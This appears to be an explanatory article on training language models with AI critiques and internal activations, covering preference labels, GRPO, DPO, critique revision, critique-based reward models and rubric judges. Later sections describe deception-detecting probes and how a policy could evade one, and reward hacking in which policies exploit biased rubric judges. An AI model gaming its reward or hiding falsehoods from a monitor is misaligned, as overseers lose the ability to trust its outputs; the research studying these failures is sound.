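# Training language models with AI critiques and internal activations as feedback

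## What does ordinary preference feedback tell a model, and what does it leave out?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers first pretrain it on a vast body of text. The pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. After the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy instead of answering. This example comes from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a textbook on post-training, the later stage in which developers train the model to answer.

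Post-training uses feedback, meaning any information about how good the model's answers are. Most of this feedback records only which of two answers is better, or gives one number for a whole answer. Researchers have begun to train on two richer sources as well. One is critiques, which explain in writing what is wrong or right in an answer and are usually written by an AI model. The other is the model's own activations, the numbers it computes internally while it reads or writes text. A small classifier can sometimes detect a property such as falsehood from these activations. How much either source adds depends on how much information the ordinary feedback already provides.

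### From imitation to preferences

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. For a prompt x and a target answer y, the loss, as Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) write it in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, is

loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the model's probability for the next token. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the target. Every token counts alike, the decisive step of a proof as much as the pleasantry before it.

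Imitation requires people to write good answers, which is slow and expensive. For many tasks, people can recognise a better answer more easily than they can write one, so in preference feedback a labeller sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. According to Lambert, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 examples for imitation and then comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train InstructGPT, the model whose recipe became the standard around the time of ChatGPT.

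Those comparisons train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because the formula depends only on the difference between the scores. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, so the loss on one comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). In practice the reward model is a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the activations at the last token into one number.

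### Maximising the reward without drifting

Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The language model under training, from here on the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts probability towards answers that score well. The standard objective is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from its starting model π₀, and β controls the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty like this, the policy can drift towards answers that the reward model scores too highly, since the reward model only approximates the judgments of the people who supplied the labels.

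This objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), which reweights the starting model's probabilities by the reward. If one answer scores a point higher than another, a β of 0.5 multiplies its odds against the other by e², or about 7.4, relative to the starting model. With a β of 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Lambert reports that many teams training reasoning models on problems with checkable answers have dropped the penalty as runs grew longer and the rewards became harder to over-optimise.

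GRPO (group relative policy optimization), introduced by the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a widely used method for the reinforcement step. The policy samples a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer receives an advantage. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the answer's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation (plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in eight passes a test and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the successful answer gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure about −0.38. In the ordinary version, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, whether or not that token contributed to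 the outcome.

DPO, or direct preference optimization, skips both the separate reward model and the sampling. It trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, with the loss

−log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, with an answer's score defined as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. DPO therefore aims at the same KL-penalised objective as reinforcement learning, using the same labels but much less computation.

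In AI feedback, a language model judges the answers instead of a person. The practice got its name from Anthropic's Constitutional AI in 2022, in which a feedback model received a prompt, two answers and principles from a written list, and chose the answer that better fitted the principles. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more and a model's costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels are consistent but share systematic biases, including a preference for the judge model's own answers. The lower price makes it possible to collect more labels, but each one still records only which of two answers was preferred.

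### What a label omits

Suppose a user asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. One answer correctly gives 16:15. Another converts 95 minutes to an hour and three quarters and gives 16:25. The labeller prefers the first, and the model is trained on the two answers and a label showing which one was preferred. The label doesn't include where the error is, why it is an error, or what the correct figure should be. The two answers may also differ in length, tone and layout, so training has to average over many comparisons to identify which differences matter.

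A third answer might convert the 95 minutes to an hour and 25 minutes, add that incorrectly, and reach 16:15 by luck. If only the final answer is checked, it gets full marks, and the update makes both errors more likely. Lambert notes the same gap in outcome reward models, which learn to predict at each token whether the final answer will be correct, because their training doesn't account for errors in reasoning. Process reward models score each step of a solution as correct, neutral or incorrect, which shows where the error is, but a step's label doesn't include a reason or a correction.

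A preference label depends only on the text the judge sees, so it leaves out why the model wrote that text. Suppose two policies write the same true sentence, one because it represents the sentence as true and the other because sentences of that kind have received high scores. Both get the same label. This is a serious omission for honesty, and more labels of the same kind on the same texts cannot correct it.

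Annotators produce some of the missing information, but training discards it. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that an annotator has to compare two answers and work out why one is better before giving even a binary label. Ordinary training keeps the label and drops the reason. It usually drops the strength of the preference too, since the Bradley-Terry model has no place for it, as *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) notes. It is less clear whether losing preference strength matters much. Meta's Llama 2 team added it to the reward model's loss function as a margin, but the Llama 3 team removed the margin after seeing its benefit shrink with scale.

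A single score also combines qualities that its designers would rather keep separate. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) treats the reward as a sum of scores for every concept that separates preferred from rejected answers, such as helpfulness and honesty. This assumes that the concepts are statistically independent, which real ones seldom are, but it illustrates the problem. If the answers labellers prefer also tend to be more flattering or more heavily formatted, the sum includes those concepts too, and the policy learns them along with the rest. The group found that training on Dolci, a commonly used open preference dataset, unintentionally made a model easier to talk out of its safeguards than it was after supervised fine-tuning alone.

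### At most one bit

A label with two possible values carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss, and it carries less when one value is much more likely than the other. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from this limit when they argue for learning from critiques in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. A reward model gives a finer score than pass or fail, but it learns to do so from comparisons that each carry at most one bit.

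Morris and colleagues give the sum for reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward. The policy may write thousands of tokens, yet without the rewards those tokens hold no useful signal about the task. With k sampled answers, the relevant information is k · H bits, where H is the entropy of the reward:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and p is the chance that an answer passes. Eight answers to a problem that the policy solves half the time yield up to 8 bits. If only one answer in a hundred passes, H drops to about 0.08 and the whole group of eight yields about 0.65 bits.

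GRPO does worse than that average suggests, because when all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability of such a group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, for G answers that each succeed with probability p. With p at 0.01 and G at 8, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.99^8, so about 92% of groups consist of eight failures. In those groups, only a KL penalty, if the run keeps one, can still change the policy, by pulling it back towards the starting model. A group would need 69 answers to have an even chance of containing at least one success. An easy problem, with p at 0.99, produces just as many groups with equal rewards, but the policy has little left to learn from it.

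*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) documents a group of eight failed attempts at a task in which the model could run code. Four attempts used their entire budget of 8,192 tokens without calling the code interpreter. A fifth stopped at a limit after one failed call. The other three worked with the interpreter up to the maximum of eight turns and settled on a dynamic program (a method that builds a solution from stored answers to smaller problems) whose stored state was wrong. The first four attempts and the last three call for quite different advice, but GRPO assigned all eight an advantage of zero.

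Teams mostly handle this waste by choosing their problems. Many sample each problem several times before training and keep those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. This reduces wasted computation, which matters because generating answers takes up between 70% and over 90% of each training step in the earlier measurements that Gholipour and colleagues collect. But selection only moves the effort to problems that already provide some signal. When the model never solves a problem (p = 0), no way of choosing prompts creates a gradient. The hardest problems therefore drop out of the training set, even though feedback about what went wrong would help most on them.

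It is harder to say how much this reduces final performance. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two GRPO variants at many checkpoints and found that relative performance was lower when the model failed every attempt on a larger share of problems (correlation −0.86). Some of that correlation is bound to be circular, because a weaker model fails more problems anyway.

There is also good evidence that a few bits of feedback can improve a model substantially. Morris and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on grade-school mathematics while changing only 13 parameters. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 parameters reached 83%. They attribute the difference to the reward correlating only with what matters for the task, so that over repeated sampling the relevant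 signal accumulates and the noise cancels. A written solution contains far more bits, but nothing marks which of them matter. One-bit feedback thus works well on problems that the model sometimes solves. The case for richer feedback is strongest where the model almost never succeeds, or where it can reach the right outcome for the wrong reason.

### Why a longer critique need not be a better one

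A critique can supply much of what a label lacks. It can point to the line where the train answer went wrong, state that 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, and give the correct arrival time. Its length is a poor measure of how much information it adds, because most of the bits in a paragraph concern its wording. For example, *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* uses a set of human preferences in which each comparison has a one- or two-sentence human rationale, and adds a generated rubric about 7.7 times as long. That ratio doesn't show how much more a model could learn from the rubric.

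*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey, makes a rare attempt to measure how much information different kinds of feedback carry. It uses HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several annotators judged each pair of answers and gave a preference, a score and written reasons. The survey tested how well each of these predicts the majority's preference. One annotator's bare preference captured most of what could be predicted, and the written reasons added only modestly. This result is weak evidence against critiques, because predicting a binary preference nearly guarantees it. The reasons carried more information about how strongly the annotator preferred one answer, an estimated 0.89 bits beyond what the direction of the preference revealed. Shuffling the texts among annotators reduced this to about zero.

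Binary labels may be a more efficient way than critiques to learn which answers people generally like. But when the goal is to find and fix a particular fault, one correct sentence of critique can be more useful than many labels. A fluent but mistaken paragraph can also do more harm than a wrong label, because the policy may learn the mistake along with the advice.

### Reading the model from inside

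Even a good critic usually works from the text of the answer, so it cannot detect that the policy reached a conclusion for a bad reason if the text shows no trace of it. The policy's activations may contain that evidence. These are the lists of numbers, commonly thousands long, that each layer of a language model produces as it processes a token. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to patterns in these lists. They call these patterns features and use probes to test for them.

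The simplest probe is linear. In the version that *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) takes as its baseline for detecting deception, the probability that a passage is deceptive is

P(deceptive | h) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant and σ is the same squeezing function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. Take a toy model with only three activations, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and a probe with weights w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b = −0.5. The weighted sum is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the probe puts the chance of deception at 82%.

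A probe's weights come from labelled examples. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a typical procedure: run the model on transcripts with and without a falsehood, record the activations at several layers (six in this case), and fit separate weights at each layer so that transcripts with falsehoods score high and the others low. Only the probe is trained. The language model stays frozen, so the probe has to rely on what the model already represents. This is the main difference from a reward model, which also ends in a linear layer over activations, but whose training adjusts the network beneath that layer until the output matches a judge's verdicts.

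Such probes take little compute and can be very accurate. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites earlier work in which linear probes, fitted on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions, detected deception in new situations with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. (AUROC is the chance that a random deceptive example scores above a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing.) It also explains why a high score can mislead. If developers fit a truth probe only where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, the true answer and the answer the task calls for are the same in every example. The probe may have learned to detect either one, and the fitting data can't be used to tell which. Just as a preference label doesn't show the reason for a verdict, a probe's score doesn't show whether the probe detects the property it was named for.

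### Where richer feedback can enter training

Critiques and activation readings can each affect four parts of training: the answer the policy imitates, the score an answer receives, the update that follows from the score, and the data. The table gives a typical use for each part.

| Point of entry | With a critique | With activations |
|---|---|---|
| Target answer | The model revises its answer in light of the critique, then learns to give the revision straight away | A probe helps to choose which sampled answers the policy should imitate |
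| Score | A judge writes a critique first and bases the score on it | The output of a probe counts towards the reward (a feature reward) |
| Learning update | The policy learns to match, token by token, what it would write with the critique in view (self-distillation) | Developers push a feature up or down during training, which changes how much of it the policy learns |
| Data | Critiques flag faulty examples for repair or removal | Features reveal what separates preferred from rejected answers, and developers filter the examples accordingly |

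How much of the extra information reaches the model depends on where the feedback enters training. A judge may write a careful page about an answer and end with a score of 6 out of 10. If training uses only the score, the policy learns no more about where the fault lies than it would from any other 6, although the score may be more accurate because the judge reasoned first. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* lists this reduction of rich feedback to scores and preference pairs as a recurring mismatch in current practice. Using the critique to write a better target answer, or to shape the update at each token, keeps more of its content but also passes on more of its errors.

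Using activations as feedback carries a risk that using text does not, because a probe usually measures the policy's own activations, which change with every update. A critic can be a separate model that stays fixed while the policy learns. Once the probe's output counts towards the reward, the policy can raise its score either by becoming more honest or by representing falsehoods in a way the probe no longer detects.

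## How can a critique be turned into a better answer for the model to imitate?

The simplest way to train on a critique is to use it once to revise an answer, then discard it. The policy answers a prompt, a critic comments on the answer, and a model rewrites the answer using the comment. Developers then fine-tune the policy on the new answer as if an expert had written it.

Suppose a user pastes in a library notice and asks for a one-sentence summary. According to the notice, the library will close for repairs from 3 to 14 June, and borrowers can return books due in that period without a fine until 21 June.

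1. The policy writes: "The library will close in June for repairs."
2. The critic comments that borrowers need to know what to do with their books, and that the summary omits the fine-free return date.
3. A reviser, which may be the policy itself, reads the notice, the summary and the comment, and writes: "The library is closed for repairs from 3 to 14 June, and borrowers can return books due then until 21 June without a fine."
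4. Developers pair the notice with the revised sentence and fine-tune the policy on the pair.

The fourth step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the notice as the prompt and the revised sentence as the target. Neither the first summary nor the critique enters the loss. After training, the policy receives only a notice and has to write the better summary on its first attempt.

### Imitation learning from language feedback

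The first tests of this recipe on large language models used comments written by people. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) commented on 100 of InstructGPT's summaries of Reddit posts. InstructGPT then wrote 20 revisions of each summary, and the group kept the revision closest to the comment according to an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Human evaluators preferred summaries from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on these revisions to the Reddit users' own summaries 51% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. With only 100 test posts, each figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance.

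A year later, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. They named the method imitation learning from language feedback and paid annotators to describe the most important shortcoming of each of 5,000 summaries. This time the embedding model chose revisions no better than chance, probably because different annotators phrased their comments differently. They instead asked a language model whether each of five revisions incorporated the comment, and kept the one for which it answered yes most confidently.

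This time the models' summaries were compared with summaries by the annotators, which evaluators had preferred to the Reddit users' summaries 72% of the time. Against this harder baseline, the model trained on revisions won 31.3% of comparisons. Training on the annotators' summaries themselves gave 28.9%, and training on the unrevised summaries gave 27.3%. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the lead over training on human summaries is slight, although the group found it at all three dataset sizes they tried. The lead is odd, since the human summaries were better texts. The group attributes it to GPT-3 already assigning the revisions higher probability, which makes them easier to learn to reproduce. But they were surprised that training on revisions also moved GPT-3 further from its starting point than training on human summaries did.

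Much of the improvement in the revised summaries came from making a second attempt and from selection. Evaluators preferred a model's revision to the original 59.4% of the time when the model saw no comment, and 63.9% when it saw one. Choosing the best of five revisions raised the figure to 69.1%. But the comments did make revisions more likely to fix the main fault the annotator had identified, raising the share that did so from 30.8% to 49.6%.

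The same experiment also tested preference feedback by training a reward model on the annotators' comparisons. Using it to pick the best of 64 summaries from a model without this fine-tuning beat every model fine-tuned on text. Picking the best of 64 from the revision-trained model did better still, winning 50.8% of comparisons against the annotators' summaries, so the two kinds of feedback evidently provided different information.

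### The revision stage of Constitutional AI

Between these two studies, Anthropic had replaced the human commentator with the model itself. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which often complied with harmful requests. They gave it about 183,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The assistant criticised each of its answers under one of 16 written principles, drawn at random, and then rewrote it. For example, when asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it first recommended an app, then criticised this as an invasion of privacy, and finally advised the user not to do it. The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision per prompt, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from every round, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it helpful.

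Constitutional AI, the best-known method built on AI critiques, first trains a model on revised answers and then continues with reinforcement learning on AI preference labels. In crowdworkers' comparisons, the model trained only on revisions was more harmless than the helpful-only assistant, but less harmless than one trained by reinforcement learning on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was also less helpful than either. The model became more harmless than the one trained on human harmlessness labels only after the preference stage, so the method owes much of its harmlessness to preference labels. Bai and colleagues describe the revision stage largely as preparation, because it gives reinforcement learning a policy that already produces some acceptable answers.

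The group also checked whether the critiques were necessary by having the model revise its answer without writing a critique first. A reward model for harmlessness scored both sets of revisions. Critiques clearly helped smaller models but made a barely visible difference at the largest sizes. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions that followed were generally less harmful than the original answers. The group kept the critiques mainly because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

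This comparison covered only the revisions, so models trained on them could still differ. Still, it is consistent with the summarisation result. The model already had an instruction to remove harmful, unethical or illegal content when revising, and a capable model could find such content without writing a critique first. A critique should help more when it contains something the reviser doesn't know or wouldn't notice.

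### Training the model to write the critique

Critique Fine-Tuning reverses the roles of answer and critique. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, gave the model a question x together with an existing answer y, which might be wrong, and trained it to produce the critique c:

loss = −log π(c | x, y)

At test time the model answers questions without any critique or revision. The hope is that learning to predict critiques makes the model work through the problem, and that this carries over to answering because the model uses the same weights for both. Small dialogue systems in 2016 had already learned to answer better by predicting a teacher's replies to their attempts.

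The experiment used 50,000 questions, mostly about mathematics, from a web-derived dataset in which more than half the answers were wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the critiques. For comparison, the researchers used ordinary fine-tuning to train the same starting models on three kinds of answers: the original ones, the original ones that GPT-4o judged correct, and new ones written by GPT-4o. The table gives average percentage accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

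| Starting model | Before training | Original answers | Answers GPT-4o approved | Answers GPT-4o wrote | Critiques GPT-4o wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 36.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 57.1 |

The comparison with GPT-4o's own answers matters most, because the same strong model wrote the training data in both cases. Training on critiques gave scores 3.5 to 11.8 points higher. Length doesn't explain the difference, since critiques cut to the length of ordinary answers still gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 55.2%. The critiques didn't have to be very good either. About 20% of a sample of 50 contained errors, and critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave 52.0%. Adding ordinary fine-tuning on good solutions made the result worse. But two of the six benchmarks are very small. On the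 2024 AIME, a 30-problem contest for American school students, the rise from 13.3% to 20% is two more correct answers.

Later work supports the effect in some settings but finds it smaller or reversed in others. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on critiques of solutions to a single problem. This raised accuracy to 42.2%, from a more rigorous baseline of 32.2% for the untrained model, while ordinary fine-tuning on one problem lowered it to 22.9%. The 10-point gain over the untrained model is more informative than the lead over ordinary fine-tuning, because ordinary fine-tuning made the model much worse.

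In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers, on the original critique dataset. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 55.6% to 44.8%. They attribute the fall to the short reasoning in the dataset, which the model learned to copy along with the criticism.

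They had the model criticise its own answers at length and kept only the critiques that ended in the correct answer. Training on these raised the same model to 60.2%, compared with 57.9% for an equal amount of ordinary fine-tuning on its own correct solutions. Averaged over four benchmarks and four models, critiques beat this baseline by between 0.8 and 2.6 points, a much smaller margin than in 2025. The filter requires an answer key, and it changes what the model learns, because a critique that reaches the right answer usually contains a worked solution. Some of the benefit may therefore still come from imitating good solutions.

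### What disappears when only the revision remains

In the library example, the revised summary adds the dates of the closure and the return deadline, but the critic had flagged only the missing deadline. Training on the revision doesn't show the policy which change was made in response to the critique, or that there was a critique, because the loss treats every token alike. The policy has to learn from many examples that readers of notices want to know what to do. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from post-training, makes the more general point that a model trained by imitation learns the expert's steps, but not why they were good or what to do when a situation matches no example.

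In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this loss. They had four small and medium-sized models act as agents in a simulated customer-service desk and a simulated online shop. An expert model reviewed every step and, for each wrong one, wrote a critique and a corrected action. The researchers then trained separate copies of each agent on the correction alone, the critique alone, or the critique followed by the correction. In all three cases, they kept the mistake in the context, with a message that the step was wrong. For a further baseline, they applied the revision recipe to actions by removing the mistake and training on the corrected action as if the agent had chosen it from the start.

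Training on critiques plus corrections beat that baseline in all eight combinations of agent and setting, by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Training on critiques alone also beat training on corrections alone every time, by an average of 5 points. Without one combination, a 4-billion-parameter Nvidia model in the online shop, these averages drop to about 5.6 and 3.1 points. The critique-only agents may also have learned some corrections indirectly, since an explanation of an error often implies the fix. But keeping the mistake in view without a critique made little difference in most cases, so the advantage came mainly from the explanation.

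This result depended, however, on the expert seeing the reference actions and grading criteria, which the agents could not see. When the researchers withheld this information from the expert, success on the customer-service tasks fell by 7.5 points on average across three agents. Two of the three then did worse than agents trained only on the fully informed expert's corrections, without explanations.

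Training on revisions also teaches the model nothing useful when a revision fails. If developers filter out failed revisions, those prompts drop out of training, as unsolved problems do in GRPO. If they keep the failures, the model learns to imitate the faults. In the 2023 summarisation study, even the selected revisions addressed the annotator's main point only 57.4% of the time, so many targets probably still had the shortcoming the annotator described. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) tested filtering with a model that generates and criticises images. The researchers kept a revised image only if the model accepted it on a second assessment, but fine-tuning on the accepted images brought no improvement in any variant they tried. Self-distillation can use a critique without first needing a successful revision.

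A model can also learn from failed attempts by training on explanations of them, because an explanation can be correct even when the attempt failed. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter coding agent attempt software repairs and explain what had gone right or wrong, then trained it only on its explanations. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real repair tasks, rose from 44.2% to 49.2%, slightly above the 48.0% that GRPO reached with twice as many updates.

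The group also trained on individual tasks that the agent had failed in all 64 initial attempts. After 40 updates, it solved one of them 1.75% of the time and another 3.29%. These are weak signs of progress, since an agent with a true success rate of 1.75% would fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time. The improvement on a third task is more convincing, with the success rate rising from about 3% (2 of 64 attempts) to 12%.

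## How can a critique improve the score an answer receives?

Training can also use a critique without showing it to the policy. A judge reads or writes the critique and then scores the answer, and reinforcement learning uses only the score. This does not require a successful revision, since a low score is useful even when nobody can produce a better answer.

### Reward models that read a critique

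Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, trained reward models with the usual Bradley-Terry loss but appended a critique to each answer, so that the loss on one comparison became

−log σ( r(x, chosen + c₁) − r(x, rejected + c₂) − m )

Here x is the prompt, c₁ and c₂ are critiques of the two answers, and m is a margin that grows with the strength of the annotator's preference. The critic comments on each answer separately, without knowing which one the annotator chose. Suppose it writes that 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, so the train can't arrive at 16:25. The reward model then only has to learn to give low scores to answers followed by comments like this one, instead of doing the arithmetic itself. The drawback is the extra computation, because the critic has to comment on every answer the reward model scores.

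The gains depended on both the critic and the starting model. The group trained reward models on 5,000 human comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. On the reasoning questions, critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy from 54.5% to 75.0% for a reward model built on Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and from 71.8% to 85.3% for one built on a 35-billion-parameter model from Cohere. Critiques from the small chat version of Llama 2 lowered the Llama 2 reward model's accuracy to 43.1%, worse than guessing. A third starting model, which Cohere had already trained on many preferences, did slightly worse with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques (87.1%) than with none (90.3%).

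Critiques also reduced the number of labelled comparisons needed. It took about 90,000 comparisons without critiques to match 5,000 with critiques from Cohere's Command R+, while 5,000 with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo outperformed 200,000 without. The group's estimate that one comparison with good critiques is worth 40 without them fits only the GPT-4 Turbo result, the most favourable case. The advantage of Command R+ critiques had largely disappeared by 200,000 comparisons.

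Some of the improvement may be knowledge transferred from a stronger model. To test this, Ye and colleagues asked Command R+ to grade the answers directly. On the reasoning questions, it gave the better answer a higher grade only 7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ties counted as failures, which probably explains most of the gap, so the comparison doesn't settle the question. The group also didn't train a policy against these reward models, so we don't know how easily a policy could exploit them.

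Critique-out-Loud, another design from 2024, has the reward model write its own critique before giving a numerical score. Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek rebuilt it on Google's Gemma 2 27B for *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025). It averaged 68.7 on four benchmarks, compared with 68.6 for a plain Bradley-Terry reward model built on the same model. Sampling eight critiques and adding up the scores gained only 0.3 points, because the score barely moved even when the critique changed a lot. The score therefore probably reflected little of the critique. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly describes these critiques as mainly a by-product of the reward.

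### Judges that write principles before a verdict

The DeepSeek group's own judge writes principles suited to the prompt, critiques the answers under those principles, and then gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. It writes the scores as text, which a program reads, and has no separate numerical output. Useful principles were hard to write. On a set of trick questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge was 75.9% with its own principles and 76.1% without any. It rose to 77.8% when the group kept only principles that had led to correct verdicts.

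The group's method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, therefore trains the judge to write better principles and critiques. It has two stages:

1. In rejective fine-tuning, the judge writes several judgments of the same answers. Developers discard every judgment that fails to give the labelled best answer the highest score. They also discard prompts on which all the judgments succeeded, since these are too easy, and fine-tune the judge on what remains. For some judgments they reveal the best answer in advance, although the judge then sometimes takes shortcuts in its critique.
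2. In reinforcement learning with GRPO, a judgment earns +1 if the labelled best answer gets the highest score and −1 otherwise. If the first answer is the better one, scores of 8 and 6 earn +1, while scores of 6 and 6 earn −1.

The reward in the second stage depends only on the scores, so a judgment with a mistaken critique still earns the full reward whenever it ranks the answers correctly.

Because the judge samples its text, each run can produce different principles and scores, and developers can add up the scores. If three judgments give one answer 7, 6 and 8 and another 6, 7 and 6, the first wins by 21 to 19 despite losing the second judgment. On the same four benchmarks, the judge averaged 67.9 with one sampled judgment, 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. Using another reward model to discard the less reliable half of the 32 judgments raised the average to 72.8. A version without the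 written principles reached only 68.0 with eight judgments, so the principles contributed to the improvement.

The plain Bradley-Terry reward model was still better at recognising correct answers to checkable questions. It scored 66.7 on that benchmark, compared with 59.8 for the new judge and 63.2 when the judge used 32 filtered judgments. Liu and colleagues left training a policy with their judge to future work, so these results also cover only fixed answers.

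Sampling more judgments probably offers limited protection against exploitation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

where the bias includes a weakness for long, flattering or self-assured answers. Adding up judgments averages out the noise, but a bias that all of them share remains, and the policy can raise its score by moving towards it.

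### Rubrics and their weights

A rubric fixes the criteria before the judge sees any answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer. In one version of their method, a judge marks each criterion as met (c = 1) or not met (c = 0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

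r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

The group gave essential criteria a weight w of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, with 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

These weights can decide which answer wins. Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn, and the rubric has three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool the burn under running water (essential) | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
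| Take off rings before the skin swells (important) | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Explain when to see a doctor (important) | 0.7 | Not met | Met |

Answer A scores 1.0/2.4, or 0.42, and answer B scores 1.4/2.4, or 0.58. B scores higher even though it omits the most important advice. If the essential criterion had a weight of 2.0, A would score higher, at 0.59 to B's 0.41. In a GRPO group of just these two answers, this would change A's advantage from −1 to +1 and B's from +1 to −1. The policy receives only the total score, which doesn't show which criterion an answer failed.

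Gunjal and colleagues had more success overall with a second version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark. The model scored 23.9% when the judge rated answers without a rubric, and 31.7% when the judge was shown a reference answer. It scored 32.0% with a rubric written without a reference answer and 35.9% with a rubric based on one. The importance labels made little difference in a separate test, where the model scored 38.8% with rubrics that lacked them and 37.2% with complete rubrics.

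HealthBench is a favourable test for this method because it also scores answers against rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini again did the marking. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test without these advantages, the relative gain over ratings without a rubric was at most 7%.

Later work found GPT-4o-mini easy to exploit in this role. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies against either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They then had three frontier models grade the answers again, and looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to accept as met at each checkpoint. With GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges wrongly credited answers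 that met only part of a criterion, left a required point unstated, or mentioned a related topic without making the required claim.

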